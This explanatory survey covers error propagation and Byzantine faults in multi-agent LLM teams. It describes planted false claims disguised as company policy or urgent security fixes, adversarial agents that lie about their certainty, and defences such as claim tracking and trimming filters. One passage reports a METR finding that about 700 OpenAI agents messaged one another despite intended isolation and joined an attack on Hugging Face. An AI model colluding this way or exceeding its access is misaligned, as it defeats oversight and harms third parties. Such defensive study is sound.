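We can learn less about false beliefs from the fitted values than the definitions suggest, because the experiment measured copying. To get a clean signal, Xie and colleagues planted a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output contained the exact string. The codeword was neither true nor false, so agents had no reason to reject it, which probably explains why δ was so close to zero.

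The good fit is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because two parameters were fitted to only four points on each average curve. When Xie and colleagues later fitted the model to records of real attacks, the mean squared error was 0.029, which means the model was typically off by about 17 percentage points of coverage. For the codeword in the three structures above, it was typically off by about 3 to 4 points.

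Another difficulty is that β was 0.92 in the chain but only 0.37 in the fully connected team, although it is supposed to describe how easily one message persuades one reader, with the links accounted for separately. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads four messages with the codeword would adopt it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or 0.84, which is not far from the chain's 0.92 for one message. Perhaps reading the same thing four times adds less than the assumption of independence implies.

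An experiment by Niu and colleagues fits that assumption better, at least for the first step. They connected six copies of Grok 4.3, a model from xAI, and gave one of them a false claim about a fictional world. That agent misled a third of its neighbours on average, whether it had two, four or five. On 12 of the 36 tasks, they let the claim spread further. It then misled 20% of the other agents when the first agent had two neighbours, and 33% when it had four or five.

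More links between agents do not necessarily make an error spread faster. Niu and colleagues show that if each sender has a fixed amount of influence to divide among its readers, the threshold does not depend on the number of links. This could happen if agents pay less attention to each message when they receive more messages, but the experiment did not test this.

### A planted error in six frameworks

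For a more realistic test, Xie and colleagues used a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They put it in the standing instructions of the first agent, or of the coordinator, in teams of three or four. In five of the six frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Camel), every agent ended up infected. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. Several of these teams included a reviewer, which evidently did not stop the error. But this is a hard test, since an agent normally trusts its standing instructions and its teammates may have no way to check whether a data source has moved.

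In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two star-shaped frameworks, an error in the hub had an infection rate of 100%. An error in an outer agent had a rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The growth model gives the hub of a four-agent star only about 1.7 times the weight of an outer agent, while the observed infection rates differ by factors of about 6 and 10. One likely reason for the gap is that workers follow a supervisor's instructions, while the supervisor is freer to ignore a worker's report. The model cannot represent this because it uses the same β in both directions.

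The wording of the claim mattered even more. In further tests, Xie and colleagues planted a single false message in the ordinary flow of work on three kinds of task: data analysis, mathematics, and science questions that required looking up a fact. They made 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and wording. When stated plainly, the claim reached the final result in under 12% of runs for every combination except MetaGPT on mathematics, where it succeeded in 47%. When they presented a similar claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in every framework but CrewAI. Presenting it as an urgent security fix worked about as well.

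CrewAI was the exception, with success rates between 32% and 52% for the disguised claims. They nearly always succeeded in LangGraph, which has the same star structure. As with the rankings in the previous section, a team's structure alone does not determine how vulnerable it is.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to undo over time because later work builds on them. As evidence, they report that intervening at step 2 left an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The argument is plausible, but these figures mostly show that an error produces more contaminated text the longer it remains. They do not measure whether early corrections succeed more often than late ones.

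### A layer that tracks each claim

Xie and colleagues' defence is a program that sits between the agents and keeps a record of where each claim came from. It leaves the team's structure unchanged. When an agent sends a message, the program holds it and works through these steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into single claims.
2. A small language model compares each claim with those the program has already confirmed. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if they do not settle it.
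3. Depending on the mode, the program may check yellow claims against a knowledge base. "Speed" skips this check and passes them on with a warning, "Balanced" checks only claims from influential agents such as coordinators, and "Strict" checks them all.
4. If any claim is red, the program returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claim and lets the rest through.

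They tested the program on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph, with plain and disguised attacks. For comparison, they asked agents to review their own messages before sending them.

| Method | Final result free of the error | Usable and free of the error | Tokens per such result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
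| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

(A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which models read and write.)

The often-quoted figure that the layer prevents infection in at least 89% of runs is an average over frameworks and attacks. It includes the plain attack, which often failed without any defence, but excluding that attack lowers the three averages only to about 86%, 90% and 93%. The variation between frameworks is more serious. In LangGraph, the Speed mode prevented 58% of infections by claims disguised as company policy, and no mode prevented more than 77% of infections by claims disguised as security fixes.

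Strict mode uses 4.5 times as many tokens per usable result as self-review and takes more than twice as long. Switching from Speed to Strict nearly triples token use and leaves five more runs in a hundred uninfected. The extra tokens and time may be justified for a medical or financial decision, but hardly for a routine summary.

Detecting the error does little good if the program doesn't act on it. When Xie and colleagues turned off the step that blocks and returns messages, only 3% of runs stayed free of the error, about the same as the 2% with no defence, and the program still used almost 35,000 tokens. Without the first step, the program judged whole messages instead of single claims, and 40% of runs stayed free of the error.

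The layer also provides a test of the growth condition. In LangGraph, Strict mode lowered the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final coverage from 80% to 4%. However, βρ(*A*) stayed above δ, as it did in AutoGen and in Speed mode. The condition therefore still implied that an error would grow in the protected teams, although it grew very little before the run ended. The size of the difference between βρ(*A*) and δ was more informative than its sign.

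### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

One agent may repeat an error while another corrects it, and a single β for the whole team doesn't capture that difference. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure each agent separately and then combine the measurements. They call their method REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents).

REPA starts with pairs of runs on the same question, one of them with an injected error. A separate language model, the observer, compares the two runs at each agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on four scales: factual error, hallucination, faithfulness to the source, and irrelevance to the task. From many such pairs, the method estimates two maps for each agent *v*:

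*x*ᵥ(in) = *A*ᵥ*f*ᵥ and *x*ᵥ(out) = *M*ᵥ*x*ᵥ(in).

Here *f*ᵥ contains the injected difference and the differences in the messages from earlier agents. The map *A*ᵥ gives the resulting difference in the agent's input, and *M*ᵥ gives the difference in its output. This *A*ᵥ is unrelated to the matrix of links above. An agent that corrects most errors has small numbers in *M*ᵥ. Because the maps are matrices, they can also represent one type of error turning into another, such as when a wrong date in the input leads an agent to invent an event.

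Suppose inputs and outputs are measured on a single scale. If the error changes the first agent's input by 0.8 and that agent's response is 0.5, its output changes by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the second agent's input map is 0.9 and its response is also 0.5, its input changes by 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and its output by 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18.

To handle feedback, REPA treats each turn an agent takes as a separate step, which turns a loop into a longer one-way sequence. It then adds up the effects along every path from the injected error to the final answer. Like the one-way chain, any such sequence has a spectral radius of zero, but the sum still measures how much of the error reaches that answer.

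Yu and colleagues tested REPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used six team designs and three models, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 respectively, where 1 means REPA ranked every condition correctly. The best simpler method, which estimates the final effect directly from the injected error, reached 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36.

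REPA predicted the size of the effect less well. On the scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly lower than the direct method's 0.25 or 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The observer received notes about the injected error, with an instruction to ignore them, and the same observer scored both the agents' responses and the final effect. This may have made the two sets of scores agree more closely than independent scoring would.

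### Finding and repairing the source

The maps can also be used in reverse, to trace a fault to its source. If a writer agent produces a poor summary, the researcher agent that supplied the material may be at fault. REPA compares each agent's decline from a healthy run with the decline that earlier agents' faults would explain, and picks the agent with the largest unexplained decline as the source. It estimates the explained part with a separately fitted set of weights, not with the maps that predict the spread.

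Yu and colleagues tested this on the Qwen2.5-14B teams by disabling the agent that generates the first answer. The method identified the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method based only on changes in each agent's own work. False positives fell from 23% to 5%. The fault was easy to recognize, though, because the disabled agent returned a notice that no answer was available. A confident false answer would probably be harder to trace. The method also requires a fault-free run on the same question for comparison, which a team doing new work does not have.

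In the repair test, the researchers disabled one or two agents and allowed each method to restore the original instructions of only one. Accuracy was 17% with the fault, 31% after restoring the agent REPA selected, and 32% in the healthy team. REPA did better than choosing at random or always choosing the last agent. It also did better than choosing the agent whose work had changed most, which suggests that it is useful to separate an agent's own fault from changes it inherited from other agents.

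REPA identifies one agent as the source, but a behaviour can also spread from several. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages although the company had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR, different agents set up the main message board, found login credentials and coordinated the work.

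### One agent's input or everyone's

The largest difference in Yu and colleagues' results is between putting an error in one agent's input (localized exposure) and putting the same error in the shared material (common exposure). Averaged over the six team designs, localized exposure lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points and common exposure lowered it by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model.

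The epidemic model helps explain the gap. Under localized exposure, the error has to spread one agent at a time, and each agent can compare it with a clean copy of the material. Under common exposure, most agents may hold the error from the start, and none has a clean copy, as with the contradictory requests in the previous section. Adding agents or links would not help much then, but checking the shared material before any agent reads it might.

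Using a better model did not protect the team. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy in every healthy team, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points under common exposure. Team design made some difference. With Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a fully connected team and from 34% to 28% in a team with a feedback loop.

These starting scores are low, which makes the losses hard to interpret. A team that answers 38% of questions correctly can't lose more than 38 points, because an error does no measurable harm on a question the team would have got wrong anyway. A loss of 4 points from 34% removes about 12% of the correct answers. A stronger team might lose more points under localized exposure because it has more correct answers to lose. But low starting scores don't explain the wide gap between the two kinds of exposure, since both started from the same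 healthy teams.

The wording of the error may explain why localized exposure caused only a small loss, while infection was nearly total in Xie and colleagues' frameworks. Yu and colleagues changed a fact in a text, such as a name or a date, without claiming any special authority for it. Such a change is more like the plain false claims that seldom survived in the frameworks than like a company policy or an agent's standing instructions.

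### Natural errors in short chains

Agents also introduce errors of their own, and these may behave differently from planted ones. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed agents' own errors through 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about ten topics, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers used reference facts and a language-model judge to give every answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1.

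Passing an answer from agent to agent reduced hallucination. The average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. The first agents' average score equals GPT-5.3's average, and the third agents' average equals Llama-3-70B's, to the last reported digit. It appears that GPT-5.3 always went first in these runs and Llama always went third, so the third answer may be better because a different model wrote it. A separate comparison varied the order. When GPT-5.3 went last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, still below its average of 0.422 when it went first. So later agents do seem to benefit from earlier answers, but this accounts for only somewhat more than half of the fall from 0.422 to 0.272.

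Jamshidi and colleagues also matched individual hallucinated claims from one answer to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, kept 21.3% as they were, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. The rest changed in other ways. Roughly 30% to 50% of the claims survived each handoff, depending on whether weakened claims count as survivors. The comparable fitted rate for the meaningless codeword in a chain was 92%. The two experiments used different models and measures, but the contrast suggests that agents filter out many errors when they know something about the subject.

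The filtering also removed correct information. About 4% of the matched claims were true statements that the next agent distorted or needlessly removed. An agent can lower its hallucination score by saying less. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains, while a single agent scored 0.792.

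## Voting and consensus rules when one member is faulty

In a majority vote among agents that answer separately, a faulty agent controls only its own vote. The damage that vote does depends on the size of the team and on how often the healthy agents make the same mistakes. Agents that must agree by exchanging messages face a harder problem, because a faulty member can mislead the others or keep them from reaching any answer.

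### The cost of one wrong vote

Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one member is always wrong, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 0.8² = 64% of the time, less often than the 80% for a single healthy agent.

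In a team of five with one such member, at least three of the other four must be right. The probability of that is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or 81.9%. The same calculation for nine agents gives the last row of the table.

| Team size | All members healthy | One member always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 94.4% |

A team of five with one faulty member performs barely better than one healthy agent and costs five times as much to run. In a team of nine, the faulty member's vote lowers the team's score by less than 4 points.

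A member that is always wrong on yes-or-no questions is the worst case. This is unusual, because the member has to identify the right answer every time to avoid it. A member that guesses at random lowers the accuracy of the team of three to 80% and that of the team of five to 89.6%.

Faulty agents can sometimes change a team's answer by forcing a tie. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026), teams of eight healthy and two faulty GPT-4o-mini agents judged claims about the climate. On one claim, five healthy agents found the evidence insufficient and three found that it supported the claim. Both faulty agents voted with the three, making the vote five to five, and the team's tie-breaking rule picked the answer that only three healthy agents had chosen. A team can prevent this by accepting an answer only if its lead is larger than the number of faulty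 members, which here means a lead of at least three votes. This rule leaves more questions undecided. In the paper's test on 50 claims, the share on which the team accepted an answer fell from 90% to 72%.

### When agents make the same mistakes

The table assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is rarely true of language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On the questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison is slightly unfair, since a team may not know in advance which of its models is best. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

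A standard formula from statistics expresses the loss as an effective number of voters. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means that the agents always fail together. Count each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, and let *v* be the variance of this count for one agent. The average over *n* independent agents has variance *v*/*n*. With correlated errors, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The team's average therefore varies as much as that of a smaller team with independent errors, whose size is

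*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that, by this measure, a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation among models that judge which of two responses is better. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they counted as about 3.5 independent voters. Three much stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had a correlation of 0.56, so they counted as only 1.41. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. The strong models shared far fewer errors with the small ones, at a correlation of about 0.07, but the small models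 were wrong much more often.

Running one model several times adds even less. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used language models to emulate individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of these voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the group that the models represented worst. Debate can also make agents' answers more alike. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), the answers of 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B ended up about as varied as those of one or two independent agents.

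Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a vote will be. Their panel of six strong judges and five small ones had an effective number of 3.83, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three strong judges from different companies had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time.

Accuracy also depends on where the shared errors fall. Imagine two large teams whose agents are right 80% of the time on average:

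- In team A, each agent is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 70% of the time on the other half.
- In team B, each agent is right 82% of the time on most questions, but only 30% of the time on one question in 26.

The correlation is 0.0625 in both teams, so neither can have an effective number above 16. Yet team A's majority vote approaches 100% accuracy as the team grows, because each agent is more often right than wrong on every question. Team B's vote can't exceed 96.2%, because most of its agents are wrong on one question in 26, and adding agents makes a wrong majority on that question more certain. *Odds Law* proves the general result that a growing team gets wrong exactly those questions on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

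Correlation between the healthy agents' errors also changes how much damage one faulty member does. In the team of three with one member that is always wrong, the vote succeeds only if both healthy agents are right. This happens 64% of the time if their errors are independent, 73% if the errors have a correlation of 0.56, and 80% if the two always fail together. Healthy agents with correlated errors outvote the faulty member more often, but they add little to what one of them could do alone.

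### Four members to tolerate one fault

So far, a trusted program has counted the votes. Without one, the agents have to tell each other their votes, and a faulty agent can report different votes to different members. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this situation using generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors.

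Three members cannot guarantee agreement if one is faulty. Suppose a manager agent tells two workers whether to release a program. Worker A receives the order "release" from the manager, but worker B reports that the manager said "wait". Either B's report is false or the manager gave two different orders, and A cannot tell which.

Adding a third worker, C, solves the problem. Each worker compares the order it received with the orders the other two report, and follows the majority. If only B is faulty and falsely reports "wait", A still has "release" from both the manager and C, so it follows the manager's real order. If the manager is the faulty member and sends different orders, all three workers are healthy and accurately report what they received, so they see the same three orders and make the same choice.

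In general, a team of *N* members can reach agreement despite *B* Byzantine members only if

*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

A team needs four members to tolerate one fault, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. These minimums apply when messages are unsigned, every message arrives on time, each recipient knows who sent it, and every member can reach every other directly. The healthy members must also follow a suitable procedure exactly, which is hard to guarantee with language models because their replies don't follow a fixed script.

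Agreement is easier than the bound implies for teams whose harness copies each message unchanged to all members, because a faulty agent then cannot tell them different things. However, the bound concerns only agreement. If the healthy agents all start from the same wrong figure in a shared document, even a perfect Byzantine procedure will lead them to agree on it.

### Trimming extreme values

When agents exchange numbers, each can protect itself by ignoring the most extreme ones. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) describes a classical filter in which each agent sorts the values and discards the *B* smallest and the *B* largest before choosing its next value.

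Suppose four agents are estimating how many hours a job will take, and one of them may be faulty. An agent whose own estimate is 12 hears 10, 14 and 50 from the others. It discards the lowest and highest of the four values, 10 and 50, and changes its estimate to 13, the average of 12 and 14. A plain average of all four would have given 21.5.

The filter works even if the faulty agent gives different members different numbers. Suppose it reports 50 to the agents at 10 and 12, but 0 to the agent at 14. The first two discard 10 and 50 and move to 13. The third discards 0 and 14 and moves to 11. The healthy estimates are now 2 hours apart instead of 4, and further rounds bring them closer.

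A faulty value can survive the trimming only if it lies within the range of the healthy values. If at most *B* values are faulty and one of them remains, the *B* largest values the agent discarded must include a healthy one, which is at least as large as the remaining faulty value. The same holds at the lower end.

However, the filter removes extreme values whether or not they are correct. If only the agent that said 50 noticed that the job includes a week of testing, trimming removes the team's best estimate.

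### Why written answers are hard to trim

Most agents exchange text, and a set of text answers has no smallest or largest value to trim. A program can turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Wolf and colleagues' Cluster & Filter does, but trimming these lists is much harder than trimming single numbers.

In *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, Vaidya and Garg (2013) studied teams that must agree on a list of *d* numbers, where the result has to be a weighted average of the healthy members' lists. They proved that tolerating *B* faulty members requires at least (*d* + 1)*B* + 1 members, as well as the usual minimum of 3*B* + 1. With 100 numbers per answer, a team would need 102 members to tolerate one faulty member.

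Trimming each number separately doesn't avoid the problem. In their example, three healthy members assign probabilities to three options. Each member gives two thirds to a different option and one sixth to each of the others. Separate agreements on the three options could all settle on one sixth, which is within the healthy range. But the results would then add up to one half, and probabilities must add up to one. Similarly, a text could stay within the normal range on every measured feature and still make no sense as a whole.

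These theorems describe what a team can guarantee against any possible attack, but a filter without such a guarantee may still work most of the time. A more practical obstacle is how differently healthy agents word their answers. In small pilot tests, Xu and colleagues found that healthy agents' explanations often differed more from one another than from a corrupted one. A filter strict enough to remove the corrupted text would also have removed much of the healthy text. Requiring a tighter output format made the healthy answers much more alike and the corrupted ones easier to separate.

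Another approach is to filter numerical scores instead of texts. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) have some agents write answers and others score them. The team then combines the scores with a geometric median, a kind of middle point that a few false scores cannot move far. The result is still only as good as the healthy evaluators' judgement.

### Agents that fail to agree on a number

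Language-model agents often fail to agree even on a single number if nobody gives them a procedure for it. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested this in *Can AI Agents Agree?* with a simple game. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50, and no number is better than any other. In every round, each agent proposes a number with a short justification, reads the other agents' proposals, and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all healthy agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

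Of 600 runs with no faulty agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement. Each team had 4, 8 or 16 members and ran on one of two fairly small models. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% for teams of four to 33.3% for teams of sixteen.

Warning the agents that some members might be malicious made valid agreement less common, even when every agent was healthy. Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with the warning and 75.4% without it. The prompt without the warning assured the agents that all members were honest, so part of the gap may come from that reassurance. Either way, the gap is a reason for caution about telling agents to distrust one another, although Huang and colleagues' Challenger, which invited agents to dispute each other's messages, barely affected a healthy coding team.

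Berdoz and colleagues added one to four faulty agents to eight healthy ones running Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number. A single faulty agent made valid agreement much rarer. Nearly all the failures were stalls, in which the agents ran out of rounds, rather than agreements on an invalid result. The rules of the game partly explain this, because the faulty agents' instructions counted a stall as a win and recommended voting to continue. If all four faulty agents in a team of twelve did so, all eight healthy agents had to vote to stop in the same round to reach the required two thirds.

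A stall is less dangerous than a wrong answer, because the harness can detect that the agents have run out of rounds and do something else, such as asking a person. Stalls are also avoidable in a game like this. Up to three faulty agents alongside eight healthy ones is within the Byzantine bound, so a procedure exists that guarantees agreement, but the Qwen agents were not given one and had to invent their own.

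### Filters around the model

Anand and Pappas tested the trimming filter in a similar game. Ordinary code removes the extreme proposals and passes the rest to the model, which then chooses its next number. They used 15 healthy agents running the very small Llama-3.2-3B, added a growing number of faulty ones, and ran 30 trials per setting. Without the filter, the agents agreed less often as the number of faulty agents rose, but with it they agreed in nearly 100% of trials.

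The Byzantine bound allows at most seven faulty agents with 15 healthy ones, but the filter kept working with more. This does not contradict the theorem, which implies only that some attack can succeed beyond that point. The faulty agents were told to push towards 0 or 50, the kind of values that trimming removes, and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who proposes numbers within the healthy agents' range could get past it.

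The filter may also help for a reason unrelated to sabotage. In ten trials with no faulty agents, code that trimmed six values from each end raised agreement from 60% to 100%. Each agent then saw only a few numbers from the middle of the range, which probably made it easier for them all to choose the same one. Success was also easier than in the earlier game because any shared number counted, even one that no healthy agent had started with.

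For written answers, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, let each agent do its own filtering:

1. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. It reads the other agents' answers and scores them in the same way.
3. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the lowest, up to a fixed number.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and keeps or revises its own.

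The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for six rounds. Most tests used seven agents: four running a stronger model, two running a weaker one, and one adversary. On 100 mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the stronger model and every agent connected to every other, the majority of the non-adversarial agents was right on 78%. The figure was only 49% when the agents instead used a method from Zheng, Chen and colleagues that relies on each agent's stated confidence, because the adversary always claimed to be completely certain.

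The gap was larger in a test with four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The healthy agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% with the confidence method, but only to 93% with the filter. Since all four healthy agents started with the right answer to every problem, a plain majority vote of the seven would have scored 100%. Exchanging messages therefore lowered accuracy by 7 points even with the filter. It also took far more computation, because the filter needs 91 model calls for seven agents and six rounds, while a vote needs seven.

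Discussion helped more when some agents were merely weak. In a fully connected team working on the 500 problems in MATH-500, the filter raised accuracy from 42% to 55% for Qwen2.5-1.5B agents and from 68% to 72% for the stronger Qwen3-4B agents.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of sabotage, in which the adversary submitted answers that a weak model had written to unrelated questions. Such answers are fairly easy to spot, and a plausible wrong solution to the right question would probably score higher. Scoring can also fail when an overconfident healthy agent rates its own wrong answer highly and discards the correct ones.

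### More reliable than traditional agents?

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more optimistic conclusion than Berdoz and colleagues. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, they report that language-model agents are more reliable than traditional agents, whose responses the experimenters supply directly. Traditional teams of seven failed completely when more than two or three members were malicious. Teams of seven language-model agents still answered 70% to 90% of school mathematics questions correctly when six members were malicious.

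The difference comes largely from how "malicious" is defined. The traditional malicious agents were always wrong, while the malicious language-model agents simply ran GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model than the healthy agent's GPT-4o-mini. The listed prompts asked both kinds of agent for a correct solution. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of the team's individual answers were right, so even if the healthy agent was always right, the six "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% of the time.

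If one agent is always right and six others are independently right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right in 82% of cases. A team could therefore reach the reported scores without the special scepticism towards false messages that Zheng and colleagues attribute to language models. The scores are also imprecise because the experimenters used ten questions per subject, and they chose those questions to separate the stronger model from the weaker one.

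The other main test is better evidence that a correct minority can persuade the others. It used harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. At first only 27% of the individual answers in the fully connected team were acceptable, but after discussion the team got eight of the ten questions right, compared with two when the agents were connected in a chain.

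Zheng and colleagues' own method builds on this by having agents adopt the answers of more confident neighbours. One version asks each agent to state its confidence, and it collapsed when Lee and colleagues' adversary lied. Another estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. False statements can't distort this estimate in the same way, but it requires access to every agent's model and a reading that can be trusted.

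The four studies also gave their agents different tasks:

| | Task | Faulty agents | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agree on any starting number | Try to prevent agreement | All healthy agents hold the same valid number |
| Anand and Pappas | Agree on any number | Push towards the extremes | All healthy agents hold the same number |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer mathematics and commonsense questions | Send unrelated answers and claim certainty | Correct answers |
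| Zheng and colleagues | Answer mathematics, safety and commonsense questions | Run a weaker model | Correct answers |

In the number games, an agent has no reason to prefer 17 to 23 except that others may choose it, and the team fails if even one healthy agent holds out. On a mathematics question, the agents can converge because each can check a proposed solution for itself, and the majority can be right even if some members never agree. Finding a bug is more like the mathematics question, while picking a meeting time is more like the number games. For the meeting time, a few lines of code that count votes or take the middle value would avoid the stalls.

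## Whether debate corrects a wrong answer or spreads it

Agents that debate before they vote can correct their mistakes, but they can also pick up new ones. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured the net effect by counting five agents' votes before and after they read one another's answers. The table gives the average accuracy over seven tests, which ranged from arithmetic to medicine and common sense.

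| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains that people credit to debate. With Llama, a vote among five agents that never exchanged messages beat a single agent by 10 points, and debating before the vote reduced that gain by 3 to 5 points. With Qwen, the loss after two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting alone was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%.

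With both models, a version of debate in which one central agent merged everyone's answers after each round did worse than a single agent. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, narrowed the gap between debate and a plain vote, but debate still didn't come out ahead. On school mathematics, the larger model scored 94.3% with a plain vote and 94.0% after two rounds of debate.

### Why the average agent does not improve

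Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which agents count answers and ignore arguments. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three answer correctly and two don't. When each agent adds these answers to its weights, the expected weights become 6 and 4, which is again 60%. This process is a martingale, meaning that the expected next value always equals the present one. A single debate can still raise or lower the agents' chance of being right. If only one agent answers correctly in the first round, the weights become 4 and 6, and each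 agent's chance falls to 40%. On average, gains in debates that start with more correct answers than expected offset these losses.

Debate can lower the accuracy of the majority vote even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If debate leads all five to the same answer without changing their average accuracy, the majority is right only 60% of the time. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

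The theorem assumes that a right answer persuades no better than a wrong one, so it is best read as a baseline for debates where neither is more convincing. Debate should raise accuracy if good arguments are more convincing than bad ones, and lower it if confident errors are more convincing.

Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth could help by using the answer key to freeze every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. With Qwen, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 71% to 83%. A real team has no answer key, so the researchers also tried two rules that use the majority instead. In one, an agent keeps any answer that matches the last majority, and in the other, it switches to the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. These rules raised accuracy to about 75% and 76%, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

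### A member that never updates

A faulty agent may repeat its answer whatever the others say. The effect is easiest to calculate when agents exchange numbers and every other agent moves to the average of all the numbers. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) traces averaging, a classical model of how opinions change, to DeGroot (1974).

Suppose two honest agents estimate 10 and 14 hours for a job, and a faulty third agent always says 30. If the honest agents adopt the average of all three estimates in each round, they move to 18, then 22, then about 24.7. Their distance from 30 is 12 after the first round and then shrinks by a third each round, to 8 and then 5.3, because the faulty agent supplies one of the three estimates. After ten rounds they are at 29.7, and they keep getting closer to 30.

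Adding honest agents only slows the drift. With *h* honest agents and one that never changes its answer, each round shrinks the distance between them to *h*/(*h* + 1) of what it was. With nine honest agents, 90% of the distance remains after each round, so it halves about every seven rounds. Trimming the extreme values, as in the previous section, would prevent the drift.

In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent that never updates also draws the others to its answer eventually, but this takes longer because each new answer counts for less as the weights build up. If two honest agents start with weights of 3 to 2 in favour of the right answer, and a third agent always gives the wrong one, the honest agents' expected chance of being right falls from 60% to about 40% after five rounds.

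### Agents that disagree without moving

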